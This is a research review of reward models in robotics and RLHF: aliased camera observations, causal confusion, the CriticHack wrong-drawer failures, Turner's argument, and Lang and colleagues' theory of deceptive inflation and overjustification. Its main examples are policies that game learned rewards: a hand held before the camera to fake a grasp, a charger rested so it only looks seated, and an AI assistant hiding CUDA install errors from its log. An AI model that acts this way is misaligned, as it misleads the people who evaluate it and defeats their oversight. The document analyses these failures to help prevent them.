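### Large reward gaps in Rewarding DINO

*Rewarding DINO* tests a ranking loss when most of the scene is visible. The model receives a sentence describing the goal and two images, one always from a camera on the gripper. Krack and colleagues kept the image and text networks fixed and trained only a small network on top of them. They used 24 simulated tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button, with 770 recorded attempts in total.

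An expert policy solved each task, random actions ran until they undid the solution, and the expert then took over again. The data therefore include many moments just before and after a solution was undone. Krack and colleagues left out pairs of states with equal rewards, so training never pushed the scores of such states apart.

Krack and colleagues then measured how often the model ranked new pairs correctly, depending on the difference in true reward. With each task's rewards scaled from 0 to 1, accuracy was above 80% for differences between 0.06 and 0.7. It fell for larger differences, which one would expect to be easier to rank. They attribute the drop to the switch from expert to random actions, which creates pairs of states that look similar but have very different rewards. For example, their model cannot identify the exact frame in which an object slips out of the gripper.

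Near aliasing is a plausible explanation for this, but it remains untested because Krack and colleagues did not measure how similar the wrongly ranked pairs looked. The accuracies are also somewhat optimistic, because they come from the best camera arrangement and the best wording of the goal for each task.

The model's confidence was fairly reliable despite these errors. When Krack and colleagues converted score differences into probabilities, the probabilities were off by an average of 4.3 percentage points, or 0.1 points with a more flexible conversion. But good calibration doesn't rule out aliasing, because the model would give each state in an exactly aliased pair a 50% chance of being the better one, and it would be right half the time.

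One of the model's worst results was on closing a drawer, a task it had not trained on, where accuracy dropped from 0.93 to 0.51, hardly better than guessing. Aliasing probably had nothing to do with this, because the images show how far open the drawer is. Krack and colleagues blame the drop on a mismatch between the simulator's reward for this task, which is almost all-or-nothing, and the model's scores, which change gradually.

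Krack and colleagues also used the scores to guide policy training on eight tasks, in addition to the simulator's own success signal. Most of the tasks needed either this guidance or the simulator's dense reward, and an assembly task remained unsolved with both. Because the simulator still decided what counted as success, these runs do not test what happens when a hidden failure earns full reward. They acknowledge that tasks where the cameras miss part of the state are a limitation, and suggest giving the model a memory or the whole recording of an attempt.

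### Errors that better data can reduce

A reward model can also score a failure highly when its input shows the failure. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) includes a simulated task in which a robot arm has to reach a target. The researchers trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons and made sure that its input contained everything needed to compute the true reward. The model ranked 96.6% of new test pairs correctly, yet a policy trained on its scores reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward.

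The failed policy folded the arm and spun it at high speed. Fast joints were slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the model learned this correlation. It gave the spinning arm an average total reward of 45 and the policy that reached the target only 3.4. This is known as causal confusion, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany success but does not cause it. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds, the policy improved drastically.

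The spinning arm scored far higher than the successful one, which is possible only if their observations differ, so exact aliasing could not have produced this result. But hidden information can make causal confusion worse. When Tien and colleagues hid a relevant part of the state in another task, the model put more weight on joint angles and other inputs that did not affect the true reward.

A lack of failure examples is another cause. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that robot reward models need much more "bad" data, meaning recordings of failed, clumsy and unsafe behaviour. They tested three reward models on videos of real robots that human evaluators had scored. For simple pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with the human ranking on 72% to 77% of pairs of videos. For tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, agreement fell to between 52% and 62%. Guessing would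 give 50%.

Many of the mistakes were clearly visible. In one video, the robot has to lift a lid without touching a bowl, but the scores keep rising after the lid hits the bowl. In another, nuts spill outside the plate while two of the three models continue to raise their scores. Lee and colleagues found similar errors in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model built for robotics. It gave the maximum score to a robot that was supposed to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

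Tian, Wu and Bajcsy then added examples of failure to the prompt of one of the models, without retraining it. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step reward values improved it by about 10% on the hardest ones.

Tian and colleagues also consider the objection that the real problem is observability, since cameras do not record force, touch or sound. They answer that people judge these videos accurately without such signals. This argument is convincing in the cases of the lid and the nuts, where the failure is plainly visible. It is weaker as a general claim, because the study uses the human scores as the standard of correctness and so cannot measure how often the people were wrong.

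For the aliased chargers, adding failure data (images of half-inserted chargers) to the training set lowers the score of the flush view, from 0.9 to 0.5 if the two outcomes become equally common. That may be worth doing, because 0.5 is a more cautious score. But the seated charger looks the same as the half-inserted one, so its score falls just as much and the difference between the two remains zero.

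### How to test for aliasing

A large spread in the rewards for similar observations is a first sign of hidden information. Siththaranjan and colleagues train models to predict a distribution of values for each input, then compute r², the share of the variance that the visible features explain. They attribute the rest, 1 − r², to hidden context. They tested this on human ratings of chatbot answers, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. With one version of their method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings. It fell to 0.53 when they mixed the two without marking which was which.

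r² can be low even when the input contains the needed information. If a network ignores a visible shadow, it will predict the same wide spread as if there were no shadow. A more direct test is to train two reward models on the same attempts and labels, giving only one of them the privileged state as an extra input. For the charger, this could be the depth of the pins in a simulator. With the depth, the squared error on flush-looking chargers should fall from 0.09 to zero. Adding more images without the depth should leave the error at 0.09.

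Tien and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison on a task in which a simulated robot feeds a person with a spoon. When the reward model's input included information about the food, the policy succeeded in 97% of attempts. Without that information, success fell to 4%, with the robot bringing the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilling the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even without observing the food, so the drop came from the missing information's effect on the reward model.

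If adding privileged state improves performance, that doesn't prove the states were aliased. In another task from Tien and colleagues, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm, and the reward model's input contained all the positions and forces needed to tell whether it had. The resulting policies failed even with more data, a larger network and fewer irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single input indicating whether the robot had scratched the itch. The model could in principle have computed this from its existing inputs, so the states were not aliased.

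The test therefore also requires training a separate classifier to predict the privileged variable from the observation alone. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on new attempts, the observation contains some of the information, and the reward model may be failing to use it. If it does no better than chance, aliasing becomes more likely, though a stronger classifier might still succeed. Both outcomes should be equally common in the test set, because otherwise a classifier could reach 90% accuracy on the chargers by always predicting "seated".

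An easier check is to compare each frame with its closest matches. *IntentVLA* did this for policies and found that about half of the matches called for a different action. The share stayed about the same when a second vision-language model was used to measure similarity, so the result does not seem to depend on how one network represents images. For a reward model, the same check would count how many close matches have a different true reward. It can find possible aliasing, but two images may be close in a network's representation and still differ in a detail that matters.

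Zhang and colleagues supplied missing information to five existing progress models without retraining them. They collected 120 recordings of tasks in which progress depends on earlier events and ran each model on them twice, once with the overall instruction and once with an instruction for the current step that included the necessary information about the past. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' average errors ranged from 15.6 to 31.0 with the overall instruction and from 3.4 to 6.7 with the step instruction, a reduction of 77% to 82% for every model.

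Part of this improvement came from Zhang and colleagues giving the models some of the answer, by marking the beginning and end of each step by hand and starting each estimate at the correct level of progress. When each model instead had to continue from its own previous estimate, the reductions ranged from 7% to 70%. The inputs were not necessarily aliased, since models that received or searched the entire recording also made large errors, even though the earlier frames often contained the fact they needed.

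## What a policy does with a reward that cannot tell the difference

When two look-alike states share a score, the score is wrong for at least one of them. This error does no harm until the score is used, but training a policy uses it thousands of times. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more frequent, so it also changes how often each look-alike outcome occurs.

### Inserting the charger or resting it

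Suppose the robot can handle the phone charger in two ways. It can insert the charger carefully, which works 60% of the time; in the other 40%, the pins visibly miss and the reward model scores the attempt 0. Or it can rest the pins in the slot openings and let go, which makes the charger look flush every time but never seats it. Let v be the reward model's score for the flush image.

| | Careful insertion | Resting the plug |
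|---|---|---|
| Attempts that end in the flush image | 60% | 100% |
| Attempts that seat the charger | 60% | 0% |
| Average learned reward | 0.6v | v |
| Average true reward | 0.6 | 0 |

Resting earns more whenever v is above 0. The policy that produces the flush image most reliably earns the highest learned reward, and it never plugs in the charger.

Changing w, the score for a visible miss, doesn't help, because no pair of scores for these two images makes careful insertion the single best policy. Careful insertion earns 0.6v + 0.4w, which lies between v and w. If v is larger, resting earns more than inserting. If w is larger, the best policy is to miss on purpose every time. If they are equal, all three policies earn the same.

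The designer could also retrain the model on new attempts. Suppose someone tests every charger by hand, so all the labels are correct. As the policy shifts towards resting, a smaller share of the flush chargers in the data are seated, so the average reward that the model learns for the image falls.

| Attempts that rest the plug | v, the reward for resting | Reward for inserting | Chargers actually seated |
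|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.225 | 30% |
| 90% | 0.063 | 0.038 | 6% |
| 99% | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.6% |

Inserting earns 60% as much as resting in every row. A smaller v weakens the incentive to rest the charger, but many training algorithms rescale rewards within each batch of attempts, which can cancel this effect. v reaches 0 only when none of the flush chargers in the data is seated. The two strategies then earn the same reward, so nothing in the reward moves the policy back to inserting.

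The result depends on how often each strategy produces the image. If the resting charger fell out half the time, resting it would earn 0.5v on average, compared with 0.6v for inserting it, and the same flawed reward model would favour the right policy.

How much this matters also depends on how people use the score. If the model is used only to filter careful attempts, it makes no mistakes, because it accepts 60% of them and all of those are seated. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. Selecting among candidates requires only that the model rank them correctly, while using the reward to shape a policy exposes the model to a policy that optimises against it. Selection can still go wrong, since a program that chose between the two charger policies by average score would choose resting.

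### Random errors and repeated errors

A resting charger that earns v is a false positive. A reward model can also make the opposite mistake, a false negative, by giving a low reward to a success. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, tested which mistake does more harm. A simulated robot arm had to move its hand to a target point, and earned a positive reward when it came close enough. The researchers flipped some negative rewards to positive at random in one set of runs, and some positive rewards to negative in another.

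The arm learned the task even when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply as false positives increased. Lin and colleagues explain that a false positive encourages the agent to return to a state that doesn't achieve the task. After a false negative, the agent can still learn from its other successes that are rewarded. They ran each experiment with only two random seeds, but the difference between the two kinds of error was large.

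These flips were not aliasing, since the arm observed the exact position of its hand. They were also milder than aliasing. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the error rate is 20%. False positives raise the average reward for failure to −0.6, while false negatives lower the average reward for success to 0.6. The gap between success and failure is 1.6 either way, so reaching the target remains the best policy. False positives probably did more harm because an untrained arm misses most of the time, which leaves many more failures than successes to mislabel. Random errors like these average out with enough data, but under aliasing the resting charger gets the same undeserved reward on every attempt, so more data does not correct the error.

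To eliminate false positives, Lin and colleagues proposed a reward that is positive only when the robot's observation exactly matches a goal image supplied by the designer. Two camera images are almost never identical, so nearly every attempt earns no positive reward. The algorithm therefore relabels each attempt afterwards, treating an image the robot did reach as if it had been the goal. The robot learns to reach many different images this way, and can then aim for the one the designer wants.

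Lin and colleagues tested their method on a simulated task where a robot pushes a 15-link rope into a given shape. It did nearly as well as training on the true state, while three rewards based on learned image representations failed to teach the task to a reasonable accuracy. They say that with these rewards, the agent exploited states that scored highly without achieving the goal.

They argue that exact matching cannot produce false positives. They assume a function f that takes an observation and returns the state that produced it. If the current observation o equals the goal observation g, then f(o) = f(g), so the robot is in the goal state.

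Aliasing breaks this step because f does not exist, since it would have to return both "seated" and "resting" for the flush image. If the goal image shows a seated charger, a resting charger matches it exactly and receives the full reward. Relabelling makes the problem worse because the algorithm stores each resting charger as a correct example of how to reach the flush image.

Under the same assumption, Lin and colleagues also show that the best policy under their reward takes at most t + d steps to reach an acceptable outcome. Here t is the fewest steps in which any policy can reach an acceptable outcome, and d is the most steps needed to get from one acceptable outcome to another. If t is 20 and d is 5, the limit is 25 steps. Under aliasing, the limit still applies to reaching the goal image but not to completing the task. The resting policy may reach the image in 10 steps and never seat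 the charger. Their own tasks largely avoid this problem because a depth camera can detect where a rope lies on a table.

### Turner's argument about momentary observations

The charger calculation is a small case of an argument that the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019). Turner starts with an ideal reward function, which assigns each image from the agent's camera the rating a wise and moral person would give it after thinking for as long as necessary. He argues that even this doesn't work, because of aliasing. His simplest example is a completely black image, which could be good or bad depending on what is happening in the dark.

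The designer then has to ask what behaviour a set of scores will produce, rather than how good each image is. The answer depends on what the agent can do. Turner considers a reward for blue pixels. If the agent can only look around, it will look at blue objects. If it can put a blue picture in front of its camera, it will do that forever. He concludes that whether a reward function is aligned with the designer's wishes depends on the environment as well as the function.

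The designer of the charger robot could try to use this by adding a reward for images of the arm leaning on the charger, which occur during careful insertion but not when the robot rests the plug. She can't tell from the image alone whether this will work, because the robot might also be able to lean on the charger without seating it, for example by pressing when the pins are against the faceplate.

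Turner states the claim cautiously. It could be impossible to find a reward function for which most of the best policies behave well, provided that the agent plans far ahead and finds the best policy, that it sees only part of the world, and that the reward depends only on the present observation. He adds several qualifications:

- Scoring the last few observations together doesn't solve the problem unless the number of observations is very large.
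- Richer observations probably make it less severe.
- It disappears if the agent observes the full state, at least in deterministic worlds with finitely many states.
- It doesn't apply to methods that grade whole sequences of observations.

He also thought it quite possible that people would end up using an approach that avoids the problem.

One commenter on the essay compared the problem to wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, and considered Turner's argument more general. An agent that can't tamper with the signal may still find an unintended way to earn reward. For instance, rewarding a robot for seeing blue may get it to gather blue blocks until it has a brush and blue paint, when it can earn reward by painting instead.

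Another commenter proposed computing the reward from the agent's internal model of the world instead of its camera image. A robot that has just rested a charger in the slots may have a model in which the pins are still outside, even though the image looks right. The designer would then have to build an accurate model and identify the good states in it. Turner doubted that identifying those states would be much easier than specifying the right objective. He asked whether these ideas could produce an agent that really maximised the amount of diamond in the world. The commenter was more optimistic, provided the agent did not exploit small errors in how its model represented diamonds.

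*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* develops the idea of rewarding what an agent doesn't perceive. It replaces the true reward with its expected value under the agent's beliefs, which preserves expected utility. For the charger, the reward would be the probability that it is seated, given everything the robot has done and observed. A resting charger would score near 0 if the robot's beliefs were accurate. But the robot can't learn from the image that resting never works, so its beliefs would need another source of evidence.

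Turner has since marked the copy of the essay on his website "No longer endorsed" because it treats reward functions as specifying goals, which he now considers a misconception. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained agent need not value reward at all.

This retraction affects predictions about what agents will want, but it doesn't change the rewards. Resting the charger in the mouths of the slots still earns v, and inserting it still earns 0.6v. The later view adds that training can strengthen resting only if the robot sometimes does it, even if resting would earn the most reward.

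### When shaping with an aliased score is safe

A reward model can also guide a policy without deciding what counts as success. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack and colleagues used their image model for potential-based shaping, so the simulator still determined success and the model's score only adjusted the reward at each step. Shaping of this kind normally guarantees that the best policy stays the same. The algebra shows that this guarantee still holds under aliasing, although Krack and colleagues believe it does not.

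Let φ(o) be the score of the image o. Moving from image oₜ to the next image earns the extra reward

Fₜ = γφ(oₜ₊₁) − φ(oₜ),

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted total is

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_T₋₁

= [γφ(o₁) − φ(o₀)] + [γ²φ(o₂) − γφ(o₁)] + … + [γᵀφ(o_T) − γᵀ⁻¹φ(o_T₋₁)]

= γᵀφ(o_T) − φ(o₀).

In this telescoping sum, each middle score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. The first score doesn't depend on the policy, because the robot has not acted yet. If the program sets the last score to 0 when the episode ends, as the theorem requires for episodes of finite length, shaping changes every policy's expected total by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

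The derivation doesn't require different states to have different scores. If each state produces one image, φ(O(s)) is a function of the state, even though it gives aliased states the same value. The guarantee also holds with a noisy camera, as long as the program uses the same image of each moment in both terms where its score appears. The sum cancels without memory, so Krack and colleagues concede more than they need to when they suggest that a model with memory could recover the guarantee.

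Aliasing does make it dangerous to forget to set the last score to 0. The table compares the two charger strategies, with γ = 1 for simplicity, a score of v for the flush image and 0 for a visible miss. It leaves out the first score, which is the same for both.

| Reward | Careful insertion | Resting the plug |
|---|---|---|
| True success signal alone | 0.6 | 0 |
| True success signal plus shaping, last score set to 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
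| True success signal plus shaping, last score kept | 0.6 + 0.6v | v |
| Learned success signal alone | 0.6v | v |

In the third row, resting becomes a better policy than inserting once v exceeds 1.5. A model trained only to rank images has no natural maximum score, so v could well be that large. In the second row, no value of v can make resting the better policy, although a misleading score may still slow training or lead it to a poor policy.

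The second and fourth rows use the same aliased model in different roles. Its use in the second row is safe only because something other than the image determines whether the charger is plugged in. On a real robot, an instrument or a person would have to test the charger, and reward models are supposed to make such testing unnecessary.

The two roles can look alike in code. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a control reward that rewards a robot at each step for how much further it has opened a drawer. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final opening minus the initial one. This is the same telescoping sum, but here there is no separate success signal and the last score is kept, so the sum is the entire reward. That works because the simulator measures the opening exactly. If an aliased progress score replaced that measurement, the robot would be rewarded for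 how the final image looked.

### Success and failure rising together in CriticHack

The main experiments in *CriticHack* test what happens when a learned model supplies the whole reward. A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. Luo and colleagues count an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer at least another two centimetres and doesn't open the middle one far enough. They started with a policy trained on demonstrations and trained it further by reinforcement learning, with Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as the reward. Robometer did not learn during the experiment. The simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer never received, showed what had really happened.

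The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second learned model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

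Training with Robometer steadily raised the success rate, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer almost twice as often as before, which the success rate alone did not show. The effect carried over to a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, policies trained with Robometer 24.2%, and policies trained on true completion 10.0%.

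Robometer had also passed the usual test of a reward model. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy's attempts, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. When the failure was a wrong-object failure, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time. The average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts.

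Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, each kind of attempt becomes more or less frequent according to

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(r/β),

where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Wrong-object failures scored 0.61 against an average of 0.32, so they grew, even though successes scored slightly higher.

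Applied to the charger, the formula can increase both true success and hidden failure, which the two-policy calculation did not show. Suppose a policy inserts the charger in half its attempts and rests it in the other half, so that 30% of attempts end seated, 50% resting and 20% in a visible miss. Seated and resting chargers have the same score, so the formula increases both shares by the same factor as the share of misses shrinks. In the limit, the seated share rises to 37.5% and the resting share to 62.5%.

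This happens if training can make the visible misses rarer, for example by improving the robot's aim. If training can only choose between the two strategies as they are, the policy ends up always resting and success falls to zero. Luo and colleagues observed a similar fall when they restricted a policy to choosing among 24 fixed noise inputs, each of which produces its own pattern of behaviour. In two such runs with one training algorithm, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Training on true completion with the same restriction produced 54 and 58 successes. In the runs where successes fell, though, Robometer tended to score wrong-object failures above successes, whereas the two outcomes in the charger example receive equal scores.

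A second task supports Turner's point about environments. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block, next to a decoy cube of nearly the same colour. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube that was. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that the policy would learn to stack the decoy only if the decoy was in the favoured position. When the decoy was there, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes were swapped, training with the same frozen model eliminated wrong stacks.

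### Aliasing or misjudged evidence?

Exact aliasing did not cause success and failure to rise together in the drawer task, although it could have produced the same pattern. Both drawers are in the camera's view. Luo and colleagues also rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with different instructions, and the scores alone rule out exact aliasing. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 on average against 0.60. If the two outcomes had produced the same images, their average scores would have been equal under every instruction. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all scores fell almost to zero. Robometer's scores depended on the type of task, but hardly on which drawer the instruction named.

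The fix also relies on visible evidence. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues moved every object the instruction did not name back to its original place, rendered the images again, and had Robometer score the new images. If a robot had opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction did not name, it now appeared to have opened nothing. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. When the researchers rendered the images again without moving anything back, wrong-object failures still increased.

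This repair would not help with the resting charger. The robot moved only the object it was supposed to move, so there is nothing to put back and the image stays the same. Better training data could also teach a model to tell one drawer from another, but not to detect the pins. *CriticHack* is therefore evidence about how policies respond to undeserved reward. The formula behind it applies to any source of false positives, but the paper does not measure how often aliasing is that source.

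Luo and colleagues also offer a check to run before training. The designer collects between 120 and 512 attempts from the starting policy, labels the outcome of each, and compares the average scores for each outcome. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they can replace, training will probably make them more common. This prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made it before training began. For robots outside a simulator, they suggest that a person could label the attempts from video. That works for drawers, but a person watching a video of the resting charger would label it a success, so the reward model would pass the check.

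## When the human evaluator sees only the observations

Human evaluators, like reward models, can mistake a failed attempt for a success. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in simulation. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera. This looked like a grasp from that angle, and the evaluators approved.

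The robot learned by a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An evaluator picks the better of two short clips. A program fits a reward function to her choices, trains the policy on it, and shows her new clips. OpenAI used about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. But the method has no standard of success apart from those choices, and the evaluators could judge only what they saw on camera.

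OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. This changed the observations but not the learning method, and someone first had to notice the fake grasp and work out which visual cue was missing.

### Learning the return an attempt appears to have

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. In their model, an attempt is a sequence of states s = (s₀, s₁, …, s_T). Its true return G(s) is the discounted sum of its rewards. The evaluator receives only a sequence of observations o. She forms a belief B(s | o), which is a probability for each sequence of states that might lie behind o, and she values what she saw at the average return under that belief:

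(BG)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

When she compares o with o′, she prefers o with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β[(BG)(o) − (BG)(o′)])),

where β sets how reliably she picks the one she values more. Real people don't choose this consistently. Lang and colleagues consider the assumption optimistic, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

Standard RLHF fits a return function as if the evaluator had seen the states themselves. Suppose that each state produces exactly one observation, so that the sequence s always produces the same observations O(s). With unlimited comparisons, training then learns

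G_obs(s) = (BG)(O(s)),

plus a constant that has no effect on which policy is best. This is the return the attempt appears to have. Training therefore favours the policy with the highest average apparent return, J_obs, which may not be the policy with the highest average true return, J.

Let q be the evaluator's probability that a flush-looking plug is seated. The learned return for the flush image is then q, regardless of how many such plugs are actually seated. If someone tested every charger by hand, the score would fall as the policy shifted towards resting the plug without seating it. With labels from video, the score stays at 0.9 as long as the evaluator believes that nine in ten flush-looking plugs are seated, even if none are.

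Giving the reward model better sensors would not correct this. The return function that Lang and colleagues consider can depend on the full state, so only the evaluator lacks information. A reward model that received the depth of the pins, but learned from someone who couldn't see the pins, would learn that depth makes no difference. Turner said his argument doesn't apply to methods that grade whole sequences, but grading sequences doesn't help when two of them look the same to the evaluator from start to finish.

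The error would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly which policy had produced the attempt and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, because the apparent and true averages would then be equal. If she knew that the robot always rests the plug, for example, she would value the flush image at 0 and wouldn't need to watch the attempt. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and in their main model the evaluator does not know the policy.

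### Two ways to look better than the best policy

An evaluator can overestimate an attempt or underestimate it, and Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of E⁺ and E⁻ over the attempts that a policy π produces. Two failures are defined by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the truly best one.

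A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return than the reference policy. The robot hand in front of the object is an example. "Deceptive" means only that the policy systematically causes false beliefs because doing so is rewarded, so the robot need not intend anything.

A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return. It sacrifices too much return to give the evaluator a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire hour-long meeting with an adviser documenting last week's work, when 15 minutes would have been enough and the rest could have gone to planning.

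Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that each state produces exactly one observation. Let π* be a truly best policy that does not look best to the evaluator, and let π_obs be a policy that looks best but is not truly best. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof takes only a few lines. For every attempt, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, so the averages satisfy J_obs − J = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻. Compared with π*, the policy π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, and therefore

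Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁻(π_obs) > Ē⁺(π*) − Ē⁻(π*).

This is possible only if Ē⁺ is higher for π_obs, which is deceptive inflation, or Ē⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. The assumption about observations matters earlier, for the claim that standard training learns G_obs. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result quantitatively. The evaluation error must favour the worse policy by at least as much as that policy loses in true return.

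The two charger strategies show that the definitions can overlap. With q = 0.9, resting the plug has a true return of 0 and an apparent return of 0.9. Careful insertion, which works 60% of the time, has a true return of 0.6 and an apparent return of 0.54. Resting is clearly deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the evaluator slightly undervalues each seated charger, and a policy that never seats one avoids that error. The name fits badly here because nothing has been justified to anyone. The theorem rules out only the case in which neither failure occurs, so it is best read as a way of sorting errors. Judging how serious they are still requires the true return.

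### Hiding an error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an AI assistant that installs software. It first installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the graphics processor. The evaluator reads only the log, and the assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages before they reach the log.

Installing the driver and stopping has a return of 1. If CUDA also installs, the return is 11. If CUDA fails, the return is −4 when the failure appears in the log and −4 − r when it is hidden, where r is how much the evaluator minds the hiding.

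A log that mentions the driver but not CUDA has two possible explanations: the assistant stopped after the driver, or it tried CUDA, failed and discarded the error. Let p_H be the evaluator's suspicion, her probability for the hidden failure. The log then has an apparent return of

p_H(−4 − r) + (1 − p_H) × 1 = 1 − p_H(5 + r).

A failure in plain view is worth −4. Hiding it therefore pays if 1 − p_H(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

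p_H < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6. An evaluator who is 80% sure that a failure has been hidden still rewards the assistant for hiding it, because an error message would have made her certain. The table gives the average returns for r = 1.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Return | Stop after driver | Install openly | Install and hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | True | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
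| 50% | Apparent, suspicion 50% | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Apparent, suspicion 90% | −4.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | True | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| 10% | Apparent, suspicion 50% | −2 | −2.5 | −0.7 |
| 10% | Apparent, suspicion 90% | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

When CUDA installs successfully half the time, raising the evaluator's suspicion from 50% to 90% makes training switch from the policy that hides errors to the one that leaves them visible, which is actually best.

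When CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after the driver, but no level of suspicion in the evaluator will make it do so. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log. Installing with hidden errors produces that log only after a failure and otherwise produces a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping. If the evaluator is very suspicious, the assistant no longer hides errors, but it still attempts an installation that will probably fail, and its true reward is 3.5 lower than if it had stopped. This is overjustification, and it happens because the evaluator's suspicion penalises honest stopping as well as hidden failures, since both leave the same log.

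In a second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation is silent by default, and a "verbose" option produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. The best policy is to install NumPy quietly, but standard training never selects it, because skipping NumPy always produces the same log as a quiet success, with no risk of an error message. Resting the charger beats inserting it for the same reason. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the long log, the assistant skips NumPy if the evaluator thinks a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success. Below that, it installs NumPy with the verbose option to prove it did the work.

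Lang and colleagues also trained reward functions and policies on the choices of a simulated evaluator. The learned behaviour changed exactly at the predicted threshold in the CUDA example and matched the prediction in all but four settings of the NumPy example. These runs confirm the algebra, but they can't show what real people believe when they read a silent log, and such beliefs may not be stable. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people to hold different beliefs about an agent's capabilities changed which behaviour they preferred. The study manipulated beliefs about ability, not concealment, but its result makes it harder to treat p_H as a fixed number that a designer could measure once.

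### What a correct model of the evaluator leaves open

Part of the trouble in these examples is that standard training falsely assumes the evaluator has seen everything. But even if the designer replaces this assumption with an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs and collects unlimited comparisons, the feedback may still not determine what the evaluator wants.

Take one observation and two sequences of states that could have produced it. The evaluator believes the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Now add c(1 − q) to the return of the first and subtract cq from the return of the second, for any number c. Her valuation of the observation changes by

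q × c(1 − q) + (1 − q) × (−cq) = 0.

The probability of each choice she makes stays the same. For the charger, let q = 0.9, with true returns of 1 for seated and 0 for stopped short. Setting c = −10 changes the returns to 0 for seated and 9 for stopped short. The expected return given the flush image is 0.9 in both cases, so an evaluator who wanted chargers left half-inserted would give exactly the same feedback. A program with access to the pin depth, trained on the altered returns, would learn to leave chargers half-inserted.

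Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 describes all such changes. The matrix B contains the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each sequence of states. Its kernel, ker B, is the set of changes G′ to the returns for which BG′ = 0, meaning that the value of every observation sequence stays the same.

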